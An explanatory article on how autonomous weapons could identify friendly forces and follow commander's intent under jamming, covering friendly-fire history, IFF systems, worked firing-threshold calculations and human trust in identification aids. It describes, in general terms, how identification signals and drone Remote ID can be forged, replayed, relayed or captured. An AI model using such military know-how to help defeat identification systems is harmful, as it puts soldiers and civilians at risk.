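# How Autonomous Systems Recognise Friendly Forces and Commander's Intent in Contested Environments

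## Friendly fire, orders and autonomous machines

Armed forces use a growing number of machines that can act for a time without a human operator. An armed machine of this kind must identify which of the people and vehicles around it belong to its own side, and what its commander wants the operation to achieve. Opponents try to disrupt both tasks, chiefly by jamming radio links and by deception.

Suppose a commander sends an armed ground robot to guard a bridge until a friendly column crosses at dawn. An hour before dawn, jamming cuts the robot's radio. Its thermal camera picks up six people with rifles walking towards the bridge from the far bank. They could be scouts from the column who took a wrong road and arrived early, or an enemy party coming to blow up the bridge. The robot's microphones have also detected heavy shelling along the column's route, so the column may have turned back.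 The robot must judge whether the six people are friendly and whether guarding the bridge still serves any purpose.

### The terms

The robot is an autonomous system, which is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human input. A driverless supply truck can also be an autonomous system. An autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets. If the robot shot the scouts because it misidentified them as enemies, that would be friendly fire, an attack by people or machines on their own or allied forces that was intended for the enemy. Military writers often call it fratricide.

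Combat identification means deciding whether a detected contact is friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. A contact is unknown if nobody has established its allegiance. The six figures at the bridge are unknown, so they may or may not be enemies.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, main tasks or method, and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The robot was ordered to guard a bridge, but the intent was to get a column across a river. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* quotes the US Army's 1993 field manual, which required soldiers two levels of command below the commander to understand the statement. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* says the statement is meant to let junior leaders depart from a plan and still accomplish what the commander ultimately wants. The same article adds that two Marines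 rarely agree on what commander's intent is, and this disagreement would complicate any attempt to give it to a machine.

In a contested environment, an opponent tries to jam, deceive, intercept or destroy the sensors, navigation and communications a force relies on. Ukraine is a clear current example. *The Future of Warfare Belongs to Old Drones With New Tricks* (Averre) describes how the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, one of Ukraine's most powerful weapons in the first months after the 2022 invasion, had largely disappeared from front-line strikes by mid-2023. Much of this was due to Russian air defences and electronic warfare, and the rest to cheaper small drones. The TB2's maker has since adapted it to carry 16 one-way drones and relay their communications.

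### Remote control, supervision and no contact

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and decides when it fires. Under supervised autonomy, the machine chooses its own actions while a person watches and can step in. Under autonomy without contact, nobody can step in, either because the link has failed or because the commander sent the machine out without one.

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive uses the same basic definition for autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and those operating without contact. The definition covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and expressly includes those an operator can override. The term is used even more loosely outside the directive. *The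 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) objects that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

A human supervising the robot at the bridge might know that the scouts were early, or that the column had turned back, and could call the robot off, but only while the radio worked. Engineers use the term lost link for the condition of a machine that can no longer exchange messages with its operator or commander, and an opponent can choose when to cause it. The amount of human control over a machine therefore depends partly on its surroundings, because designers can give it an override but cannot guarantee that anyone will be able to use it.

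### What drones did on their own in 2026

Most military drones in 2026 still relied heavily on remote control. According to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in mid-2026, drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. But a single small attack drone typically takes three to six people to operate. One flies it, others watch the sensors or prepare the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike. Most of these drones need a continuous link to their operator and fall or drift off course without it.

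But partial autonomy is common. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. It is less consistent on full autonomy. It states that no country has fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" in the second means something less than being able to plan a route, navigate without satellite signals, find a target and choose how to strike it. The first statement is more specific and safer to rely on.

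Some decisions are also moving from individual drones to battlefield management software. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. It now also helps keep drones out of each other's way and helps users tell friend from foe. CSIS expects such software eventually to select targets and assign weapons for a whole force. A wrong entry about who is friendly, which today might mislead one crew, would then reach every drone that takes its tasks from the software.

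The United States is reorganising around such machines. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a way to bring military drone operations together. Two months later the command's planners issued guidance with near-term deadlines for setting it up, as *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December.

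### How common friendly fire has been

For decades, military writers put friendly fire at about 2 percent of casualties. After the 1991 Gulf War, a US House committee asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to investigate. The office's report, *Who Goes There* (1993), found the 2 percent figure far too low. In the few historical cases with good data, friendly fire accounted for at least 10 percent of losses. The office thought that 15 to 20 percent "may be the norm, not the exception".

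Friendly fire was undercounted partly because casualty forms had no entry for it. In Vietnam, clerks filed such cases under headings like "misadventure". Full disclosure could also end a career. Often the people involved did not know that the fire was friendly. After night fighting off Guadalcanal in the Second World War, the crew of the US cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits from shells carrying green dye, the colour another American cruiser used to identify its own splashes.

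Better numbers came from medical records. James Hopkins, a doctor who served with a US battalion on New Georgia and in Burma, recorded the cause of every wound in the battalion and interviewed men after each action. Other surveys drew on autopsies. In Vietnam, researchers counted wounds from four types of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands. Their count is a minimum because it leaves out wounds from all other types of friendly weapon.

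| Survey | Share of deaths due to friendly fire | Share of wounded |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15% | 11% |
| Bougainville, 1944, autopsied dead only | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–68, 500 autopsies | at least 10% | – |
| Gulf War, 1991, all US forces | 24% | 15% |

The Gulf War row counts 35 of 148 deaths and 72 of 467 wounded as friendly fire. (A table in the same study lists 146 deaths, which gives the same rounded percentage.) The row uses a wider definition than the others, which follow the US Army in requiring that the shooter believe he is firing at the enemy. Eight of the 35 died because a missile malfunctioned in flight or an artillery round burst early. Without them, the count is 27 of 148, or about 18 percent, which is high but no longer out of line with the Pacific surveys.

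Several features of that war pushed the share up. American losses to enemy fire were very low, so each mistake made up a larger part of the total than it would have in a war with heavy losses on both sides. Nearly all the shells fired were American. US tank rounds also contained depleted uranium, which left a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could prove cases that earlier armies would have missed. The 35 come to well under 1 percent of the 20,000 or more Iraqi dead. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that comparison better suited to wars between equals, where relative losses help decide who wins. When victory is not in doubt, it reasoned, a country cares most about what is killing its own soldiers.

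No aircraft was shot down by friendly fire in 1991, because control of the air was so complete that commanders could set very restrictive rules for shooting at planes. However, friendly fire did bring down aircraft between 2003 and 2026.

### Why identification and intent belong together

Past incidents suggest that friendly fire is only partly a failure of recognition, so a machine with good enough sensors would avoid only some of it. The US Army sorted 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, all involving direct fire, where the shooter aims at a target in view. It attributed 45 percent to poor coordination, 26 percent to misidentification and 19 percent to inexperience, with the rest unexplained.

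Evidence from exercises supports this. A RAND study examined 18 cases of friendly fire at the National Training Center in California, where units fight mock battles with lasers in place of shells. In half the cases, the shooter needed only to know where a neighbouring unit was to avoid the incident. In another third, knowing the position of a single stray vehicle would have been enough. The remaining sixth, in which friend and enemy were close together, required a device that could query the target directly.

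These categories are less distinct than the percentages make them appear. A gunner who has lost his bearings and fires on a friendly tank has also failed to recognise it, so an analyst could file the case under either heading. The study's chapter on remedies, *Avoiding Fratricide*, reports a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared when every unit had either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect means of identification. Most incidents result from a chain of errors, so preventing one of those errors is enough to prevent the incident.

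A force can also kill its own troops without mistaking them for the enemy. On 24 July 1944, near Saint-Lô in Normandy, American bombers were to open a gap in the German line. Crews were to release their bombs when the lead aircraft of their group did. A faulty bomb rack on one lead aircraft released early, the other 15 aircraft followed, and the bombs killed 25 men of the US 30th Infantry Division and wounded 131. The next day, dust from the first bombs hid the targets. Later crews aimed at the dust as the wind carried it towards the American positions, and short bombing from this and other errors killed 111 more. The 15 crews that followed their leader on 24 July carried out a sensible procedure after it had stopped serving its purpose, and a machine that executes instructions literally can fail in the same way.

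The opposite failure occurred in 1991, when tank crews understood their mission well enough but misidentified their targets. Two American units were moving in parallel at night, on either side of a gentle rise, with Iraqi infantry between them. The Iraqis fired rocket-propelled grenades at one unit's vehicles. Tank crews in the other unit mistook the explosions for the muzzle flashes of Iraqi tanks and shot back, hitting American vehicles.

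The plan also helps soldiers tell friend from enemy. They treat a vehicle coming from the rear as probably friendly and one cutting across the planned line of advance as probably hostile. In another Gulf War incident, an American tank unit had heard by radio that all of a second unit's vehicles were behind it. It destroyed two Iraqi tanks that crossed its front, and minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Everything the crews knew of the plan suggested that these were Iraqi too. One gunner noticed the hot wheels typical of American infantry vehicles on his thermal sight and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were the second unit's scouts, who had got ahead and were heading west while reporting that they were going north.

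The robot at the bridge is in much the same position as those crews. Its strongest evidence that the six figures are hostile is a timetable that puts no friendly troops on the far bank before dawn, and that timetable may be out of date. The German army faced this problem on a large scale in 1940. It drew safety lines on the map to keep its aircraft from bombing its own troops, and the lines worked well until the tanks broke through deep into France and the front began to move by the hour. German aircraft then attacked German units much more often, although the pilots had not become any worse at recognising tanks.

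## What "friend" means and how sure a machine must be

People often confuse four questions about a contact: what it is, whose side it is on, what it is doing, and whether anyone may lawfully attack it. The robot at the bridge needs answers to all four, and an answer to one seldom settles the rest. Its camera may show beyond doubt that the six figures are adults with rifles, but scouts and saboteurs both carry rifles. If the six are enemy soldiers walking forward with their hands up, the robot still may not shoot them. If they are farmers firing at the column, they belong to no army, but they lose their protection as civilians while they fight. If they are the lost scouts and shoot at the robot because they mistake it for an enemy machine, they are still friendly even though their action is hostile.

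### Friendly, neutral, hostile and unknown

Three of the four categories of combat identification describe the contact itself. A friendly contact belongs to one's own or an allied force, a hostile one to the enemy, and a neutral one, such as a fishing boat or an airliner, to neither. The fourth, "unknown", means that the observer has not established which of these the contact is. The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that gives the US Defense Department independent advice, called it "don't know". The robot classifies the scouts as unknown because it has not established whose side they are on.

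The label also hides the reason for the doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), published in the technical journal of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, separates four problems:

- The evidence may be imprecise, like a blurred thermal image.
- It may be unclear which object the evidence belongs to, for example when radar tracks break off or run close together.
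- Sources may contradict each other.
- The object may be something that is not on the machine's list of possibilities at all.

A closer look helps with a blurred image, but not with a party of deserters if the software has no category for deserters. The mathematical model in the paper's title lets a computer leave some of its belief unassigned, whereas ordinary probability would divide all of it between friend, neutral and hostile. The computer can then distinguish a contact with strong but conflicting evidence from one with no evidence, though a simpler program might put both at 50 percent. The robot must still decide whether to shoot, and it is hard to see how it could do so without eventually reducing the evidence to a single number.

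Rules of engagement add tests of conduct. US forces' standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Either permits self-defence, whoever is responsible. Once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members without waiting for either. Hostile intent is probably the hardest of these tests to give to a machine because it requires predicting what people are about to do, and armed people walking towards a bridge look much the same whether they plan to cross it or blow it up.

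American rules of engagement have generally used "positive identification" to mean reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. The term is misleading because it refers to the target's status rather than the person's identity. A soldier can positively identify a gunman without knowing his name, and knowing exactly who a prisoner is gives the soldier no right to shoot him. The rules set no percentage for "reasonable certainty", so whoever programs a weapon has to choose one or find a substitute.

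### What the law protects and what orders protect

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) sets out the main legal duties, most of which come from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers may attack only military objectives. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is not civilian, and must call off attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. They may not attack enemies who are surrendering, already prisoners, or too badly wounded to fight. This last duty covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, even if the attacker fails to notice.

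None of these duties concerns the attacker's own comrades. Their protection comes mainly from military orders, such as rules of engagement, boundaries between units and agreed recognition signals. A commander may therefore accept one risk to friends to avoid another, for instance by calling artillery down close to his own trenches to stop an assault, but he may not set aside the ban on attacking civilians in this way. Under the 1977 treaty, attackers must presume that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. No treaty requires them to presume that a vehicle is friendly when its identity is in doubt, so commanders decide for themselves whether to do so.

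Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot recognise surrender or injury and are therefore unlawful. Wood replies that the law governs how people use a weapon more than what the weapon is. He argues that a system must either recognise when an enemy is out of action or operate under limits that keep it from attacking anyone who might be. The automatic guns that many warships carry against incoming missiles meet this requirement easily, because a missile cannot surrender. The argument seems right as a reply to a blanket ban, but the robot at the bridge faces people, so it would need either to recognise when they are out of action or to have a much narrower job.

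### Same vehicle, different side

Two identical objects can be on opposite sides, because allegiance is not a physical property. During the Cold War, a weapon's type usually showed which side it was on. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that this was ending, because enemies and allies might now own the same hardware. The Defense Science Board gave Mirage and F-16 fighters as examples.

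Even a perfect camera may then contribute little. Suppose that 90 of every 100 tanks are friendly, and that 40 percent of the friendly tanks and 80 percent of the enemy ones are of the same design. Of the 100 tanks, 36 friendly and 8 enemy ones have that design. If a machine recognises the design without error, the probability that the tank is friendly falls from 90 percent to 82 percent. If the design made up the same share of each side's tanks, recognising it would leave the probability at 90 percent.

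Civilian vehicles raise a similar problem. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used them to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount rapid assaults. A force that does this regularly has a duty to mark the vehicles, but even a marked car is harder to classify than a tank.

A friendly vehicle captured by the enemy still matches everything a classifier learned about it, and a database may still list it as friendly until somebody reports the loss. If its identification equipment still works, it may also answer a coded question correctly for a time. Conversely, friendly troops driving a captured enemy vehicle risk being fired on by their own side. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes a simulator experiment in which participants shot more friends when friends might carry a conspicuous feature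 normally associated with the enemy.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an enemy drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, and killed three US soldiers. A day later Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted two anonymous US officials who said the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning to the base at the same time, and so had not tried to shoot it down. This account of mistaken identity did not hold up well.

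According to The Spokesman-Review, officials soon said they believed instead that the drone had flown too low for the base to detect. They added that the base had no weapons that could destroy a drone anyway, only electronic equipment to disable or divert one.

The Army's investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained in heavily redacted form, does not fit either account. The base's radar did pick up an unknown object approaching from the south at about 5:31 a.m. The watch team and a powerful surveillance camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the new contact as a threat, and the explosion came four minutes later. Crew members told investigators they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft".

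The returning drone therefore mattered mainly as a distraction, and the attackers may have timed their strike to exploit it. As far as the released pages show, the crew left the enemy contact labelled as unknown, not friendly, but acted as if it were harmless. The Army withheld more than half of its report, so someone may have briefly thought the object was American.

About 90 minutes earlier, the crew had received an intelligence report that local militias were openly discussing an attack. But their radars did not classify contacts as drones or anything else, the night shift lasted twelve hours, and the team under the enlisted leader in charge did not feel "fully empowered to make important decisions". The base had asked for a better radar and an air-defence system that could shoot down drones, but had received neither. Better software for telling drones apart would have addressed only one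 of these problems.

### How much silence should count

IFF equipment sends a contact a coded question and checks the reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the contact is a friend, but silence is much harder to interpret.

In an invented but reasonable example, 900 of 1,000 contacts are friendly and 100 are hostile. Ninety-five percent of friends answer the coded question correctly, and the rest are silent because their equipment is broken or missing. One percent of enemies manage to fake a correct answer, and the rest are silent. The silent contacts are then 45 friends and 99 enemies, so a silent contact is friendly with probability 45/144, or 31 percent. If jamming lets only 60 percent of friends get a reply through, there are 360 silent friends and still 99 silent enemies, and the probability that a silent contact is friendly rises to 360/459, or 78 percent.

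The robot's equipment shows no reply in both cases, but jamming makes silence weaker evidence of an enemy. Without jamming, an enemy is about 20 times as likely as a friend to be silent, and with jamming only about two and a half times as likely. A machine that still uses the unjammed ratio under jamming will treat many friends as probable enemies. Jamming barely weakens a correct reply as evidence, since a contact that gives one is at least 99.8 percent likely to be friendly either way.

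Two simplifications in the example make the machine look more reliable than it is. The first is that the example has no neutrals. If 800 of the contacts are friendly, 100 hostile and 100 neutral, and the neutrals carry no IFF equipment, then without jamming the silent contacts are 40 friends, 99 enemies and 100 neutrals. The chance that a silent contact is a friend falls to 17 percent, but that does not justify shooting, because the chance that it is an enemy is only 41 percent. This is why the Defense Science Board objected that existing IFF sorted contacts into those that reply and those that do not, even though a contact in the second group is "not necessarily a hostile".

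The example also assumes that the robot asks only once. If it asks twice, gets no answer either time, and treats the two silences as independent, its estimate that the contact is a friend drops from 31 percent to about 2 percent. But a friend with a broken transponder will be silent every time. If broken equipment is the only reason friends fail to answer, the second silence adds almost no information, and the estimate should stay at about 31 percent. Any program that combines several sources can make this error, and its estimates will be most confident where its sources fail for the same reason.

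### When the odds justify firing

A robot should shoot only if p, the probability that its target is a friend, is low enough that shooting is better on average than holding fire. Let B be the value of stopping an enemy and C the harm of killing a friend, and count holding fire as zero. Shooting gains B with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p, so on average it is worth (1 − p)B − pC. This is positive only if p is less than B/(B + C). If killing a friend is nine times as bad as stopping an enemy is good, the robot should fire only if p is below 10 percent. If the two weigh the same, the threshold is 50 percent.

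The table applies the rule to a silent contact in the two-sided example and in a version where only half the contacts are friendly.

| Share of contacts that are friendly | Friends whose reply gets through | Chance that a silent contact is friendly | Hold fire if C is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 31% | 2.2 times B |
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 0.28 times B |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 20 times B |
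| 50% | 60% | 29% | 2.5 times B |

The top and bottom rows give nearly the same result under very different conditions. Jamming makes silence weaker evidence of an enemy, but a larger share of enemies makes a silent contact more likely to be one, and here the two effects roughly cancel. A robot that drives from a friendly rear area into mixed territory therefore needs a new estimate even if its radio works as before.

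The rule covers only targets that the law allows. A high value of B cannot buy permission to attack people who are probably civilians.

### Who sets the values

The Defense Science Board gave the job to the commander in the field. It argued that rules of engagement cannot be fixed permanently because they depend on whose territory the fighting is in, how many civilians are present and what equipment allies carry. It expected that the rules might include thresholds for a computer's statistical estimates. Human commanders never have to write down B and C, and the board accepted that they work by judgement.

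Whoever sets an autonomous weapon's firing threshold also sets, knowingly or not, a ratio between the value of a friend's life and the value of stopping an enemy. An engineer who sets a weapon to fire when it is 95 percent sure that a contact is not friendly has in effect decided that a friend's life is worth 19 times the value of stopping an enemy. The commander might agree with that ratio, but he may never have heard of the setting, and people tend to choose figures like 95 percent because they are familiar.

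The right ratio can also change during a mission. Stopping a demolition party is very valuable if the column is about to cross the bridge. But if the column has turned back, the bridge may no longer matter. In that case B falls towards zero, and the robot should hold fire even if the six figures are very probably hostile. B depends on what the commander wants the bridge for, so the robot cannot determine B without that information.

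Setting C so high that the machine almost never shot a friend would leave more of the enemy alive to kill friendly troops. The Defense Science Board illustrated this with a range of rules, from one under which nobody may fire and the enemy kills freely to one under which troops fire at everything and kill many of their own. Total losses are lowest somewhere between, where some friendly fire remains. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same argument, and the logic is sound, but neither body quantified how losses change with the rules, so their argument does not show whether a given army is too cautious or too aggressive. Better identification shifts the point of lowest losses, because it lets a commander loosen the rules without killing more of his own troops.

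The comparison between firing and holding also leaves out the option of waiting for more information. The Office of Technology Assessment said that in many Gulf War cases the shooter was in no immediate danger and could have taken longer. It thought stricter rules might save lives when one side can see and shoot much further than the other, but added that a slower American advance might have let the Iraqi army escape encirclement. A robot can often wait longer than a tank crew because it risks only itself. It has less room to wait at the bridge, where a delay could also prevent the column from crossing.

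Actions other than shooting have their own thresholds. At Tower 22, an order to take cover would have disturbed the sleep of about 350 people. If an alarm does a hundredth of the harm that a timely warning prevents, it makes sense to sound it whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. The crew did not need to know whose aircraft it was to justify an alarm.

### How people treat an "unknown"

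The Office of Technology Assessment believed that most shooters would hesitate to fire if their only reason was that a contact had failed to reply. Experiments suggest that people are more willing to fire than this, although few of the experiments used experienced soldiers.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied the problem most directly, as part of the project Bryant describes. Their simulated aid copied a device in which a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal and a friend's helmet sends a reply. If no reply came, the target could be hostile, neutral or friendly. The researchers counted how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends, and from these rates worked out how ready each person was to fire. They could then compare this with the best possible readiness, calculated as in the firing rule from the share of enemies and the scores for right and wrong shots.

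Participants estimated the aid's reliability poorly. They relied on it according to how much they trusted it, but their trust did not match its accuracy. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they relied on it about as much as they should. In a later experiment by the same group, participants distinguished friend from enemy better when a symbol on the display faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display showed both the identification and its reliability.

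Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, ran two experiments in a modified computer game, each with 24 volunteers drawn from defence laboratory staff and students. Participants guarded a checkpoint and had to shoot enemies and spare friends. In the first experiment they worked with no aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF light that turned blue for a friend and otherwise stayed dark, or with a hand-held map of friendly positions. Both aids significantly reduced the shooting of friends and raised the share of enemies shot, and neither was clearly better. But there were no neutrals and the light never failed, so a dark light always meant an enemy. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of a perfect aid and did not test how people handle an unreliable one.

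In the second experiment the map ran ten seconds late. Participants still shot over 90 percent of enemies, but they shot far more friends than with a live map, probably because they took a figure with no dot beside it for an enemy when the dot had not caught up. Warning them about the delay made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues that disclosure helps, but their participants learned the aid's error rate, which a shooter can use to judge how far to discount the aid. A shooter who knows that a dot is ten seconds old still does not know where the friend has gone. The warned trials also always followed the unwarned ones, so habit may have played a part.

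The instructions probably also affected how readily people fired. In pilot studies, participants had worried so much about shooting friends that they held back too often, so Bryant and Smith told the volunteers that enemies who got past would attack an orphanage, which raised B in the firing rule. Another experiment in Bryant's summary instead changed the expectations of 28 Canadian reservists, who read before some sets of trials that there was a general threat in the area. They then wrongly identified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile, though the effect was marginal, and were not significantly better at spotting real enemies.

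*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, a Virginia Tech thesis, varied how clearly shooters could see and how reliable their rifle-mounted aid was. Both factors affected how many friendly targets they shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly affected how many enemies they missed. The harm from an unreliable aid may therefore be almost entirely friendly fire, which an experiment that counted only enemies hit would not detect.

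A machine can apply the probabilities without a person's misplaced trust, but only if it has an accurate reliability figure, which changes from minute to minute under jamming. The machine could estimate this figure by repeatedly querying friendly units whose positions it has on record and counting how many replies arrive. If most of those units have gone silent, an unknown unit's silence is weak evidence that it is hostile. The estimate would still be rough, because jamming that blocks a unit behind the robot may not reach one on the far bank.

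## Identifying friends by coded signals and position reports

A force can identify its own members by using IFF equipment to query each contact and receive its reply, or by using friendly-force tracking to collect position reports from every unit. Both are cooperative identification methods, which work only if the contact takes part.

### Question and reply

An IFF system has two parts. The interrogator sits on the ship, aircraft or vehicle that may shoot, and the transponder on the contact. An encrypted exchange runs like this:

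1. A radar detects a contact, and the interrogator sends a coded query in the same direction as the radar beam.
2. The transponder checks the query and ignores it if the code is wrong.
3. If the code is right, the transponder computes a reply from the query and a secret key, a number that all friendly sets hold. It broadcasts the reply in all directions.
4. The interrogator uses its own copy of the key to work out what the reply should be. If the two match, the operator's screen marks the contact as a friend.

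In the encrypted mode of Mark XII, an American system from the 1970s, the reply is three pulses that start after one of 16 possible delays. Asking several times helps expose an impostor, because one who picked delays at random would be right one time in 16 but would get four in a row right only once in 65,536 attempts.

A valid reply proves that a working transponder with the current key is in roughly the right place, but not who is operating it or that nothing hostile is flying beside it. Replies from different aircraft can also overlap. A standard unencrypted reply lasts about 20 microseconds, and radio waves travel 300 metres in one microsecond, so the reply is about 6 kilometres long in the air. Two replies overlap if the aircraft differ by less than about 3 kilometres in their distance from the interrogator, because both the query and the reply travel farther for the more distant aircraft.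 The Office of Technology Assessment gave this figure as 6 kilometres, which leaves out the query's extra travel.

The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence than a valid reply. A friend may fail to answer because its transponder is broken, its crew loaded the wrong key, a hill blocks the signal, an enemy is jamming it, or it belongs to an ally with different equipment. In busy airspace, hundreds of queries a second can reach one aircraft and overload its transponder. The chance that a silent contact is a friend depends on how common these problems are, as the worked examples in the previous section showed.

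A reply is also more useful to some shooters than to others. The defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an approaching aircraft as hostile until something shows otherwise, so a valid reply may save the aircraft's crew. A fighter pilot patrolling a wide area assumes that a contact may be a friend and needs evidence that it is an enemy, which IFF cannot supply.

### From a bigger echo to encrypted replies

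Early radar showed every aircraft as an identical spot. In July 1940 German bombers began joining formations of British bombers returning home at night, and British radar operators could not tell them apart. British engineers had already tried fitting aircraft with antennas that strengthened the radar echo, but these worked only when the aircraft flew in certain directions. Each later identification set fixed a fault in the one before it.

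| System | Introduced | What it fixed | What remained wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I | 1939, trials only | Amplified the radar pulse and sent it back, which enlarged the echo on the screen | The pilot had to adjust it in flight, and it gave a usable signal about half the time |
| Mark II | 1940 | Adjusted itself and scanned several radar bands | New radars soon used frequencies it did not cover |
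| Mark III | about 1942 | Used one frequency of its own, whatever the radar | Replied to anyone who sent a pulse on that frequency |
| Mark X | early 1950s | Put questions and replies on separate frequencies, and later allowed 4,096 different replies, enough to tell aircraft apart | Still replied to any correctly formed question |
| Mark XII (Mode 4) | 1970s | Encrypted the question, so that transponders could ignore strangers | Easy to jam, with keys that were awkward to change |
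| Mark XIIA (Mode 5) | about 2016 in most of NATO | Brought newer encryption and longer messages | Shares the sky with older equipment |

The German air force suffered badly in the Second World War because its aircraft carried transponders that replied to British signals as well as German ones. British night fighters used a device to trigger the transponders, then followed the replies to their source. When German crews realised this, they switched their transponders off, so German guns and fighters attacked many of their own aircraft.

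The table leaves out Mark XV, which the United States cancelled in 1990. It would have resisted jamming and changed its codes automatically, but the American forces needed at least 17,000 sets and could not afford one for every aircraft. An expensive IFF system can do less good than a cheap one if it leaves more friendly forces without sets, because they cannot reply when challenged.

### Forged, replayed, relayed and captured signals

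An opponent can abuse an IFF system by forging a question, which makes friendly transponders reveal themselves, or by forging a reply, which makes an enemy look like a friend. Encryption protects against both, as long as the codes are too complex to guess and the opponent does not have the key.

Encryption alone does not stop an opponent from recording a genuine signal and sending it again later. The defence is to change the codes before the recording can be used. In the late 1960s the US Navy flew a system that did this automatically, and Mark XV was meant to change codes on a fixed schedule, perhaps every second. This requires synchronised clocks in thousands of sets, which was a serious engineering problem at the time but is much easier today.

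A relayed signal is harder to counter, and new codes do not help, because the opponent is forwarding a friend's genuine, current reply from somewhere else. Relaying delays the reply, however, so an interrogator can check whether it arrived later than the distance measured by radar would imply. A transponder can also answer nearby interrogators at lower power, which leaves less signal for others to pick up.

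No code protects against a captured transponder, because its replies are genuine. Many Second World War sets contained a small explosive charge to destroy them. Its switch was next to the power switch, and pilots set off the charge by mistake often enough that engineers eventually secured the switch with thin wire. Modern sets can erase their keys when someone opens them, keys can expire quickly, and operators can remove a lost set from the list of friends. Expiry takes time and removal requires someone to notice the loss, so a captured set may work for hours.

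Many countries require civilian drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio under a scheme called Remote ID, which has none of these protections. *TBRD* (2025) points out that receivers cannot check who sent a message, so anyone can forge, relay or replay one with ordinary equipment. Digital signatures would solve much of this, but they are long compared with the messages. The paper's title refers to TESLA, a method in which the sender attaches a short code to each message and reveals the key slightly later. The receiver stores the message and checks it when the key arrives. That delay may be too long for an air-defence crew, though a police officer watching a stadium could probably accept it.

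### Keys and allies

Someone has to get the same secret keys to every friendly set, replace them regularly and keep them from the enemy. In the early 1990s, the keys were printed and loaded mechanically. Some American air-defence units in Europe told the Office of Technology Assessment that handling the keys was such a burden that the units could not train properly with their IFF equipment. The office suspected that poor motivation was part of the problem, since the keys carried only a low security classification.

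Engineers were then developing a way to distribute keys electronically. A headquarters sends out partial keys, which are useless to an eavesdropper, and a computer at each base combines them with information it already holds to produce the full keys. Nobody needs to see the keys, so there are no paper copies that could be stolen.

An autonomous system cannot receive new keys while its link is down. If the robot at the bridge carries one day's key on a two-day mission, it and friendly forces will be unable to recognise each other on the second day. If it carries a month's keys, an enemy who captures it could pass as a friend for up to a month. A planner has to guess how long the robot may be out of contact and load enough keys for that period, with few to spare.

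Sharing the keys with allies increases the risk of losing them, but forces without the keys cannot answer coded challenges. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that identification technology too secret to share would be of limited use in a coalition formed at short notice, like the one that fought Iraq in 1991. Mark XII was uncommon among America's allies in 1993, and Germany restricted its use because of radio interference. Most NATO members have been moving to Mode 5 since about 2016, but they have kept Mode 4 running alongside it for longer than planned so that no member is left out.

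Old standards are hard to remove once many users depend on them. Engineers designing the Mark X reply intended its time slots to be 3.0 microseconds apart, but the first batch of components produced a spacing of 2.9. They used the parts anyway to save time, and military and civilian aircraft around the world still use that spacing.

This history is now repeating with drones, which have many more manufacturers. Lee (2026), in *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability*, argues that AI is increasing the use of drones and the need for allied countries' systems to work together. A shared identification signal would be a sensible place to begin, because friendly forces may shoot down a drone that cannot identify itself, which is a more serious problem than being unable to exchange video with an ally.

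### Friendly-force tracking

In friendly-force tracking, each unit works out its position, usually from satellite signals, and sends it by radio to a server or to neighbouring units. The neighbours' screens then show the unit as a symbol on a map, blue in most Western armies. This helps with the most common cause of friendly fire in the exercises described earlier, not knowing where a neighbouring unit was.

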